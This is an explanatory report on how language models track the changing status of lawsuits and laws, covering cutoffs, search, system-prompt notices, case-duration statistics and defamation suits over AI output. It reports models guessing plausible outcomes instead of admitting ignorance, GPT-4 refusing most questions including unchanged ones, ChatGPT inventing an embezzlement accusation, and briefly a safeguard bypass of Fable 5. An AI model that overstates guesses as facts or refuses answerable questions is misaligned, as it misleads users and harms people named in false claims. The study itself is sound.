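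Modern models show a similar pattern. Pęzik and colleagues found a stepwise decline in Claude Sonnet 4 and two drops in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at September 2023 and March 2024.

Stated cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the official date. A model may therefore have some information about a ruling issued after its stated cutoff.

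### Why models sometimes favor newer law

The usual error so far has been to give an outdated answer. In legal reasoning, researchers have found the opposite error, in which models apply a newer law to a case governed by an older one. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a new law generally doesn't govern earlier events. If a dispute decided in 2023 concerns a guarantee from 2016, the judge will usually apply the older law.

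The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, and asked which provisions applied and in which version. All nine scored over 70 percent when the new code applied and below 25 percent when the old law did. Between 69 and 94 percent of the errors, weighted by how many laws each case required, came from applying the new code where the old law governed. At most 14 percent came from applying the old law where the new code governed.

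Missing knowledge doesn't explain these errors well. The models correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88 to 100 percent of the time, and they scored above 80 percent on questions about when the new code applies to earlier events. A short hint to consider the timing of events raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14 percent to about 50 percent, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 2 percent to between 10 and 13 percent.

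*Asking For An Old Friend*, a German study by Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), found only mixed evidence that models have a built-in bias toward recent law. The answers to its questions depended on a superseded version of a statute. Models answering from memory did only slightly better on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was large only when the models could search the web.

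Even if the Chinese result holds more widely, it doesn't contradict the findings about office-holders and addresses. In those tests models gave outdated answers, whereas in the Chinese cases they applied the newest law when an older one was correct. In both, the model seems to give whichever answer it associates most strongly with the wording of the question, regardless of date. For an address, that is likely to be the province that appeared beside it for decades. For a contract dispute described without its legal reasoning, it may be the Civil Code, which Chinese lawyers now cite in nearly all such disputes. Both problems shrink when the prompt directs the model to the relevant time. But none of these studies counted how often each version appeared in the models' training text, so this shared explanation is an inference.

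A legal change also differs from a change of president. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the old version of an amended law remains the right answer for the period it covered. The same is true of a stage in a lawsuit. If A v. B was pending in August 2026 but no longer pending in December, a model trained only to give the newest status would get a question about August wrong.

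A model could make both errors about Marine Le Pen's case. It might give her March 2025 sentence as the current one, although an appeals court replaced it in July 2026. It might also give the newer sentence when asked which one she faced when she first appealed. Her further appeal was still before the Cour de cassation on 17 October 2026.

### How a model invents a typical outcome

A model can describe an ending to A v. B without having any information about one. Many of the contract suits described in its training data end in a settlement, and the question "How did A v. B end?" implies that the case is over. "The parties settled" is therefore a likely continuation, and once the model has written that, "for an undisclosed sum" is likely to follow. The result may read exactly like a remembered fact.

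*ViAdminShift* found models doing something similar. MiniMax-M3 never gave only the correct new province when asked a plain question, but did so 43 percent of the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question added only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models with the same pattern did so between 1 and 8 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that these models were guessing a plausible neighboring province once they learned from the question that provinces had merged.

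Including a date in the question can also lead a model to invent changes. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 had both learned about the reform, and a date helped them recall real changes. But it also led them to place some unchanged wards in neighboring provinces, and their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by roughly 20 percentage points.

A guess can also be right, which makes the problem harder to see. Prior and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about 115 changes to German law that came after its training data. Answering from memory, it reached the correct legal conclusion 40 percent of the time, but none of its answers earned a perfect score for reasoning. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so a model could be right while applying the wrong law. The prompt included a sentence for the model to use when it lacked information. GPT-5.1 never used it, while Claude Sonnet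 3.7 used it 22 times. Training that rewards a lucky guess more than "I don't know" would encourage guessing.

Outcomes are even easier to guess in criminal cases, because most federal defendants in the United States plead guilty. A model that reported a guilty plea for every finished case would usually be right. But it would be wrong about everyone who went to trial or whose charges the prosecutors dropped, and a false report of a guilty plea would harm those people most.

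So a correct answer to a dated question doesn't prove that the model recalled the outcome. One check is to ask the same question about similar lawsuits that are still pending. If the model reports settlements in those too, its correct answers about finished cases may also be guesses.

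## Can search or an inserted notice supply what memory lacks?

A model's memory does not include the settlement that A and B reached in September. The model can get newer information from a web search or from a notice the developer puts in the system prompt. Search can cover almost any dispute, but the model has to decide to search, word the query, choose among pages of different dates, find the status of the case and state it correctly. A notice avoids most of those steps, but somebody has to write one for each dispute.

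### How much search helps

In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) asked models 200 hand-checked questions about news events from November and December 2025. Most questions needed facts from more than one article. The models could make up to five searches and open up to five pages per question.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
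|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Search helped every model, but the results depended heavily on the search system. GPT-5.2 rose from 74 to 90 percent with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82 to 40 percent with Anthropic's. The researchers couldn't control how many searches the companies' services made, and could only speculate about the causes.

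These models are from 2025, and current ones probably score higher. But the test would still be limited, because the researchers left out questions whose answers might change, so an article from the day of the event is as good as a later one. An accurate article about a lawsuit can be out of date a month later, so even a score of 90 percent doesn't show that a model can find the latest status of a case.

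### Deciding to search and wording the query

A model that remembers A v. B as pending already has an answer, and nothing in the user's question indicates that the answer is old. The model's internal state may not help much either, since Hossain and colleagues could barely use it to predict outdated answers. A developer could instead have the model search whenever it remembers no final decision in a case, but this rule would miss cases that reopen after a final decision.

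Some models try to search but fail because they format their search or page requests incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues report that this happened in 44 percent of samples for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a user, unaware that A v. B has settled, asks, "When does A v. B go to trial?" If the model searches for the same words, the best matches will be articles about an upcoming trial, all written before the settlement.

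*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for personal facts. It uses 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date, such as when someone who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. One of the systems tested, LightMem, stores past conversations and retrieves entries from them. An old entry came first in its results 84 to 88 percent of the time when the question mentioned the old situation, and about 26 percent of the time when it didn't. For a lawsuit, a neutral query such as "A v. B status December 2026" should therefore work better than one that repeats the user's assumption.

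One search is often not enough. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from one search to three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 53.5 to 79 percent and GPT-5.2 from 62.5 to 72.5 percent. Their questions were designed to need several sources, but a question about a lawsuit may also need several, since an appeal goes to a different court and sometimes has a different name.

### Choosing among pages of different dates

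When Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. According to the EBU toolkit, Copilot had accurately cited a CBC story from 2023. Checking the answer against its source would not have revealed the error. In another answer, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC page from 2006.

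The same thing could easily happen with a legal dispute. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The next day, ABC News published *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), and Chow (2026) published *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Both headlines were accurate, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 1 July that access was coming back. If a model's search in December returned only the stories from 13 June, its answer would be that Fable 5 was offline.

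Sorting by date would solve that case because the return of the models was also big news, but the end of an ordinary lawsuit gets far less coverage than its beginning. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamBench, a test built around this imbalance. It contains 15,354 news documents about 605 events from 2016 and 2024–25. Models were given up to a week of documents, with several stories mixed together, and answered multiple-choice questions.

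Selecting the articles whose text best matched the question raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, only from 89.7 to 90.2 percent. This kind of matching doesn't account for which article is newer. Giving the model a list of key facts grouped by event raised its score to 95.3 percent.

Even with those lists, models got 21 percent of questions about the current state of affairs wrong. One model, asked who was then Israel's deputy defence minister, had four names from different events to choose from and picked one from an earlier event. The largest model tested, Mistral-Large, got only 4.3 percent of such questions wrong, which suggests the problem shrinks considerably as models improve, although Lee and colleagues consider it a limitation at every scale. But the test covers a week at a time, while the pages about a lawsuit may span several years.

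Search can favor newer information. It did in Prior and colleagues' study of German statutes, perhaps because websites replace a statute's old text when the law changes. News articles about a lawsuit, however, mostly stay unchanged.

### Extracting the status

Every model Zhang and colleagues tested searched more often than it opened pages, which suggests that the models often relied on the snippets a search engine shows under each result. A snippet might include "the judge ordered B to pay" but cut off before the sentence reporting that an appeals court had suspended the order.

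A model can also have the right information and fail to use it. When ChatGPT wrongly named Francis as the current pope, the source it cited reported that Leo XIV had succeeded him. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT answered from memory instead of using the source.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, warn of the same risk in law, where a model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about the exception in a retrieved document. They put 202 questions to three commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. Between 17 and 33 percent of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. GPT-4, answering from memory, did worse.

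The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, so the rates describe tools that are now more than two years old. The kinds of mistake are still instructive, because several would mislead someone asking about a live case:

- Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized a federal sentencing provision as unconstitutional. In fact the defendant had argued this, and the Tenth Circuit rejected the argument in 2023.
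- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the 2023 decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.
- Westlaw's tool gave a ruling by a panel of appeals judges as the court's position, although a larger group of judges on the same court had overruled the panel.

The error about the sentencing provision is the most worrying for pending cases. News reports and court filings are full of the parties' claims, and early in a lawsuit there may be little else. A model that confuses a party's argument with a ruling would make a stage error even if it found the right page.

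### Stating what the search found

The final step is to use the newer fact in the answer. *STALE* gave ordinary models the conversation history, including both the old and the new remark, so they didn't need to retrieve anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 55.2 percent. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, the model scored 92 percent if asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 30 percent if the question assumed that the old fact was true.

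The scores were lower still when models had to infer one change from another, such as that someone with a broken leg can no longer cycle. In these cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 14 percent of the questions that assumed the old fact right. Lawsuits have many such links. If an appeals court overturns a finding of liability, the damages award is normally overturned too, and a settlement usually makes the trial date irrelevant. A model could read that A and B had settled and still give a date when asked "When does A v. B go to trial?"

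The scenarios in *STALE* never state outright that the old fact has changed, but a news report of a settlement usually does. The low scores therefore probably overstate the problem for well-reported outcomes. They may be more accurate when the only clue is indirect, such as a company's annual report that no longer lists the suit.

Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that reviews old entries as soon as new information arrives and keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or unresolved. With it, the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, rose from 8.7 to 68 percent. Before the model starts writing, a search tool for lawsuits could similarly put the events it finds in order and mark which ones later rulings have replaced.

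### When the search finds no ruling

Sometimes a search turns up the complaint and an early ruling but nothing later. This is stronger evidence that the case is still pending if the search was likely to find any outcome that existed.

Let p be the probability, before searching, that the case has ended. Let r be the probability that the search would find a report of the ending if there had been one. If the search never turns up false reports, then

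P(ended | no report found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a case has ended. If it is a contract suit that few reporters follow, a search might have a 30 percent chance of finding the outcome if there is one. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the case has ended only from 50 to 41 percent. For the prosecution of a famous politician, the search might have a 95 percent chance of finding an outcome, so finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5 percent. These numbers are made up, but they show why an empty search is much stronger evidence that a famous case is still open than that an obscure one is. A search is also less likely to find the outcome if the query is badly worded or the model reads only snippets.

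A court's docket, its running list of the filings and orders in a case, is much more likely than news coverage to show that the case has been resolved. If a trial court dismisses a suit, its docket will normally show the dismissal, whether or not any reporter noticed. A docket is therefore usually better evidence than news of a case's procedural stage and the date it reached that stage, and an up-to-date docket with no final order is good evidence that the trial court hasn't finished with the case.

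Dockets have gaps too. An appeal has its own docket at another court, a judge may seal some filings, and a private settlement may appear only as a dismissal. An investigation that hasn't led to a charge or lawsuit usually has no public docket, so news and official announcements are better sources. Dockets can also be hard to find, because US federal courts put theirs online through PACER, a paid system that ordinary web searches mostly don't reach.

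### What a notice in the system prompt can do

Anthropic wrote an account of the June export controls into the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. The account gives the dates when both models were released (9 June), access was suspended (12 June), the controls ended (30 June) and access returned (1 July). Anthropic used the same wording in the prompt versions of 24 July, 30 October and 9 November.

The prompt also tells Claude to confirm these events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny that the suspension happened. This is an exception to the prompt's general rule that Claude should neither confirm nor deny later events it cannot check. Without the exception, a user who asked one Anthropic model about the suspension of another might get a noncommittal answer. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the notice on his blog, said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about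 the controls.

Anthropic adds that things may have developed since it wrote the notice, so Claude should look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise suggest checking Anthropic's site. The warning is necessary because a notice can go out of date just as a news article can. This one has lasted well because it describes finished events in the past tense, with dates, but it doesn't include the date it was last checked. The latest event it lists was on 1 July, so a model reading it in November couldn't determine whether there had been no developments since then or nobody had checked for any.

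The notice also leaves out most of what a curious user would ask next, including the reason for the controls and the conditions for lifting them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on 26 June, so the notice's single date of 1 July is a simplification. The German broadcaster DW cited a letter, seen by Reuters, in which the commerce secretary wrote that the government had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

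Another sentence or two in the notice could cover some of this, but notices cannot cover legal disputes in general. Each one takes up space in every conversation, relevant or not, and somebody has to keep it current. The 9 November version covers no other dispute and reaches only people who use Anthropic's own apps. Notices make most sense for the few disputes that many users are likely to ask about.

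### Who writes the account?

Anthropic wrote its model's account of the export controls, which were the subject of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The account is fairly neutral. It doesn't argue that the order was mistaken, and it instructs Claude to describe the dispute fairly rather than give an opinion. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, independently gives the same start and end dates for the controls.

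The choice of further reading is less balanced. The notice links to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on 12 June, the day the order arrived. Anthropic argues there that the bypass had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. This is one side's case, made before the government lifted the controls, though it may well be right. The other source the notice suggests, for when Claude cannot search, is Anthropic's own site. A link to an independent record would have been a simple improvement.

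Outsiders can judge the wording of a notice more easily than the company's choice of which disputes to include. Anyone can compare a published notice with news reports, but a user cannot tell from an answer that the company left another dispute out. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its apps, so outsiders can look for omissions. If a developer kept its prompt secret, users might not know that the company had written the account they were reading.

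## How likely is it that a case has moved since the model was trained?

A model that has been given no notice about a dispute and finds nothing useful by searching can still estimate whether its information is out of date. Court statistics show how long lawsuits usually last, so the model can often reasonably estimate the chance that a case has ended or reached a new stage, although predicting the outcome is much harder.

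### The chance that a case is still pending

Let S(t) be the share of similar cases still pending t months after filing. If a case was pending at age a, the probability that it is still pending after a further gap of g months is

P(pending at a + g | pending at a) = S(a + g) / S(a)

Dividing by S(a) leaves out the cases that ended before age a, since this one is known to have lasted that long.

The simplest assumption is that the same fraction of the remaining cases ends every month, so a case's age doesn't affect how likely it is to end. If the median time remaining is 12 months, the probability that a case is still open after g months is 0.5^(g/12), which is 0.71 after 6 months and 0.35 after 18.

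In A v. B, the probability that the suit is still pending is 0.71 if we count the 6 months since the stated cutoff, but 0.47 if we count the 13 months since the last good report. A model that counted from its cutoff would describe the suit as probably pending when it had more likely ended.

The formula also works for a single stage, if S(t) is the share of cases still at that stage t months after reaching it. Stages are shorter than whole cases, so "the parties are exchanging evidence" will usually go out of date sooner than "the suit is pending".

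### What court statistics say

The 12-month median is made up, but some courts publish figures that can replace it. The Judicial Council of California's *Trial Court Operational Metrics* (2026) gives the share of civil suits that courts closed within 12, 18 and 24 months. The table shows the share still open, S(t), for larger suits in 2024–25, and includes two counties whose figures differ widely.

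| Courts | Pending after 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months | Chance that a suit pending at 12 months is still pending at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting California courts | 35% | 22% | 14% | 0.40 |
| San Francisco | 52% | 36% | 26% | 0.50 |
| Tulare County | 19% | 8% | 4% | 0.21 |

Statewide, a suit pending at 12 months had a 63% chance of lasting another six months, and one pending at 18 months had a 64% chance. A constant rate of resolution is therefore a fair approximation for the second year, though the median time remaining is about 9 months rather than 12.

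If A v. B were an average California suit, it would have been 8 months old at the last good report and 21 months old when the user asked. Interpolating between the published points gives about 50 percent of suits still pending at 8 months and about 18 percent at 21 months, so a suit pending at the last good report had about a 35 percent chance of still being pending when the user asked. If a search with a 30 percent chance of finding the ending found nothing, the chance that the suit had ended would fall only from 65 to about 57 percent.

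These estimates probably slightly understate the chance that a case is still pending. The figures cover only cases closed during the year, and California courts closed only 81 of these larger suits for every 100 new ones, so slow cases accumulated without being counted. Some large counties, including Sacramento and Riverside, did not report. Some of the closed cases may also still be on appeal.

Federal figures show how badly a single median can mislead. The median duration of civil cases closed in the year to 30 June 2026 was 6.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). A year earlier, it was 22.5 months. Most of the difference is probably due to a large group of cases from a single Florida district, which had a median of 47.7 months. They made up 148,428 of the 355,243 cases counted nationally in U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From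 Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025), which covers the year to 30 September 2025.

So the answer depends heavily on which cases count as similar. In the same table, cases that closed without any court action took a median of 5.1 months, while the 1,462 that ended during trial took a median of 30.7. The judge in A v. B has already denied a motion to dismiss, so the suit has outlasted many of the quick cases. Other contract suits that survived such a motion would be a better comparison, but neither court system's table lists them separately. Users also ask about cases that are still pending, which are disproportionately slow. On 30 June 2026, 26 percent of pending federal civil cases were more than three years old.

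### When a date is known

The constant rate is a poor assumption when a trial or ruling is scheduled. On 17 October 2026, Marine Le Pen's appeal was still pending before the Cour de cassation, which had said it might rule by early April 2027. A constant rate with a median of six months would imply a 29 percent chance of a ruling by mid-January. The real chance is probably much lower, because a ruling is most likely around the date the court gave. A model whose training data included this date should treat the appeal as probably pending if asked in February and probably decided if asked in June.

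Appeal deadlines have a similar effect, since a judgment can become final the day the deadline passes. Trial dates are less dependable, since judges often postpone them and parties often settle shortly before trial. A case may therefore become more likely to settle as its trial approaches, even though the chance of a verdict stays near zero.

### Predicting how long facts last

Researchers have built systems that make this kind of estimate for facts in general. In an early example, *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained small language models to predict how long a fact would stay true. On questions from real web searches, the predictions were within three years of the right duration for 65 percent of facts, compared with 11 percent for guessing the average duration every time.

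They then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact had not changed since training. If the system was 80 percent confident and the fact had a 40 percent chance of being unchanged, the adjusted confidence was 32 percent. The test used 322 questions, with systems trained on answers from 2018 and graded against answers from 2021, by which time nearly half of the answers had changed. The average difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 27 to 13 percentage points for one system and from 43 to 24 for another.

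However, lowering confidence by the same amount on every question also reduced the difference, to 18 and 26 points. Much of the benefit came from being less confident overall, and less from identifying which facts had changed.

The method also ignores how long a fact had already been true, because it uses S(g) instead of S(a + g)/S(a). The two are equal when the rate is constant but can differ greatly otherwise. Suppose suits of some kind nearly always end between 20 and 24 months after filing. A suit that was 18 months old at the last report is very unlikely to last another year, but the method estimates that probability as S(12), which is close to 1.

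Zhang and Choi also put their questions to GPT-4, which declined to answer 86 percent of them, including 79 percent of those whose answers had not changed. Current models may be less cautious, but the result shows that a model can decline too many questions when it allows for change without estimating how likely the change is.

A simpler task is to sort questions by whether their answers can change. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues collected 4,757 questions, mostly from real users of a chat assistant, and translated them to cover seven languages. Their small trained classifier scored 0.91 out of 1 on this task, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. They also found that whether an answer could change predicted GPT-4o's decisions to search the web much better than measures of uncertainty did.

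Lawsuits are hard for such a classifier to sort. Pletenev and colleagues point out that facts about a person's life stop changing when the person dies, so classifying them correctly depends on whether the person is alive. The classifier also had trouble separating finished events from ongoing ones. The answer to "Who won A v. B?" is permanent only if the case is over, so sorting the question correctly requires information about the case's status that the model may lack.

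*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never", and also marks questions whose rate of change depends on circumstances. For instance, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change hourly during the Games but not at all between them. Similarly, a lawsuit's status may stay the same for a year and then change in an afternoon when a jury returns a verdict.

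The best of six open models chose the right class 52 percent of the time and was within one class of it 79 percent of the time. For questions whose rate varied, the researchers gave this model two contexts that called for different classes. It was right about 45 percent of the time in each context, but right in both for only 14.8 percent of questions. Two unrelated guesses with that accuracy would both be right about 21 percent of the time, so the model was probably often giving the same class whatever the context. A model that does this would make little use of a trial date. However, the labels came from another language model, and human annotators agreed with only 76 percent of the ones they checked.

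### Predicting who will win

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. They collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. At each filing, they used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, based only on the record up to that point. The most useful predictor was how the most similar earlier cases had ended.

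The model's forecasts were right for 61 percent of later cases that it had not been trained on. Always guessing "settlement" would have been right 45 percent of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90 percent probability, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one filing in twenty.

A v. B would probably not be among them, because cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than those between individuals. Waiting for more filings wouldn't help much either, because among cases of the same length, the forecasts were no more certain near the end than at the beginning. Hard cases also lasted longer, so the suits still open at a language model's cutoff tend to be the hardest to predict. A chatbot relying on news stories in its training data also has far less information than this forecasting model, which had the court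 record.

Even these results depend on labels that are partly wrong. The researchers took each outcome from the court record, and when a private settlement appeared there only as a dismissal, they counted it as a loss for the plaintiff. If A and B had settled this way, the data would show that A lost, even if B had paid everything A asked for. Recorded losses make up 44 percent of the cases, and nobody knows how many of them were settlements. A confident forecast of "plaintiff loss" may therefore mean only that the case will end in a dismissal, and a chatbot would overstate it by saying "A will probably lose."

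A model that names an ending has to be right both that the case is over and about how it ended. Under the constant rate, A v. B had a 53 percent chance of being over by December 2026. If it followed the overall shares in the data, it had about a 23 percent chance of ending in a recorded loss for A, 18 percent in a recorded settlement and 12 percent in a win. It had a 47 percent chance of still being pending, about twice the chance of a recorded loss, the most likely ending.

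Asking a chatbot who should win doesn't solve the problem, because its answer can change when the question is repeated. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on federal appeals in which the judges had disagreed. They changed the names so that models couldn't recall the result, and asked each question 20 times, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about the winner on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found that they weighed the arguments differently but contained no unsound analysis.

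These models are old and the cases were chosen to be hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how current systems would do on ordinary suits. But they show that a consistent answer isn't necessarily reliable. Claude 3.5 picked the same winner all 20 times on almost nine in ten questions, yet it agreed with the actual court only 53 percent of the time. The share of a model's repeated answers that favor A may therefore look like a probability, but it isn't a good estimate of A's chance of winning.

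### Should users get a probability of the outcome?

People have good reasons to want a forecast of how a case will end. A supplier deciding whether to sign a contract with B needs some idea of whether B will have to pay damages, and will guess if the model offers no estimate. Lera and colleagues note that lawyers are often overconfident about their own cases, and that forecasts available to both sides could bring earlier and cheaper settlements. Insurers and investors already make such estimates, so withholding them from everyone else may increase their advantage. Readers can also check a stated probability against the outcome once the case ends, which is hard to do with a phrase like "A has a strong case".

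The same researchers raise a fairness problem. If forecasts work best in routine cases, they may mostly help companies that file thousands of similar suits against people without lawyers. They are also least useful in the most uncertain disputes, where people have the greatest need for help.

A more serious objection applies to forecasts about named people. Guilty pleas are so common in federal court that a model could give almost anyone facing federal charges a 90 percent chance of conviction without using any evidence from the case. Many readers would take the number as a judgment about that person. Someone repeating it might drop the "probably" and report a conviction that never happened. Careful wording would lower this risk but wouldn't eliminate it.

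The objection is much weaker for a contract dispute between two companies. In such a dispute, a model could reasonably give figures on how similar suits have ended, if it makes clear that the figures describe those suits and that A v. B may already be over. When a person is accused of a crime, a general conviction rate adds almost nothing to what the user knows about the case and could do real harm, so the model should give the last known stage and its date without the rate.

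## Does a general warning excuse a false statement about a lawsuit?

Most chatbots display a disclaimer that their answers may be wrong, and it stays the same whatever the user asks. If a model tells someone that an innocent person faces fraud charges, the developer can argue that the disclaimer warned the reader. A Georgia court accepted a version of this argument in 2025, and a Munich court rejected another version in 2026. Two more American suits that may depend on it were still pending in November 2026. All four cases are about defamation (false statements that damage a reputation) or its German equivalent.

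### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a news site about guns, was looking into a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, recounts what happened and quotes the court's order. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them correctly. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after two more attempts it produced a summary that falsely said the foundation had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation sued.

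Walters sued OpenAI, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output as a statement of fact about Walters. OpenAI had warned users repeatedly that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't read the link and had no information about the period in question. Riehl knew from experience that it made things up, he had the real complaint, and within about ninety minutes he had worked out that the story was false. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he also sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to notice the error. The judge added that a statement is not defamatory if its reader doesn't believe it.

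The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The judge replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT would tell Riehl.

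The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing. He couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and to recover damages without proof of loss, he would have had to prove actual malice.

OpenAI would therefore have won even if the judge had given the warnings no weight. Their timing also makes the case a weak precedent for disclaimers. The notice about the cutoff came after the false summary, and only because Riehl asked a further question, so someone who stopped reading at the summary would never have seen it. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge applied a standard that gives the reader "time for reflection", which may be why a later warning could count. The earlier warning about the link could even have misled a less experienced user into assuming that the third attempt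 had worked.

Goldman, who thinks the suit was hopeless from the start, points out that if disclaimers alone were enough, no suit of this kind could succeed. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight as people come to trust AI more. Tedone, a lawyer in England, expects that a similar claim would be hard to win there, because English law requires serious harm to reputation, and a false statement does very little harm if its only reader doesn't believe it.

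yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), an overview by a Taiwanese public relations service that cites the court papers, found no report of an appeal as of 15 November 2026. Georgia normally allows 30 days to file one, so the judgment is very probably final.

### The Munich ruling

The Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I, 2026) decided a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", as Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes", followed by claims that the publisher tricked customers into subscriptions and had ties to companies that were in fact unrelated to it. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about somebody else.

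The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an injunction. Google argued that the overview's links showed users where the information came from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users may well know not to, but held that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply that rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The court also noted that the overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that if everyone distrusted overviews and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

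That last argument applies to almost any standing disclaimer. A company that promotes a product as a quick way to get answers can't easily argue that nobody should rely on those answers.

On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. The courts in the two cases viewed warnings differently, but the cases also differ in other ways.

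| | Walters v. OpenAI | Munich ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A chatbot that had said it could not open the document | A summary presented as the answer to a search |
| Reader | One journalist who knew that ChatGPT invented things | Ordinary users, including hasty ones |
| Fault | Walters had to prove it | Not required for an order to stop |
| Truth | Nobody disputed that the statement was false | Google had to support the most damaging factual claims |
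| Remedy sought | Damages | An order to stop |
| Stage of the ruling | Summary judgment, after discovery | Interim injunction |

The different fault requirements explain much of the result. A warning matters in a negligence claim because it is some evidence that the developer took care, but it matters much less when a court is deciding whether a company must stop repeating something false. The courts also considered different readers, and a warning that is enough for an expert may not be enough for other readers. Judge Cason asked what someone in Riehl's position would have understood, whereas the Munich judges asked what the general public would understand.

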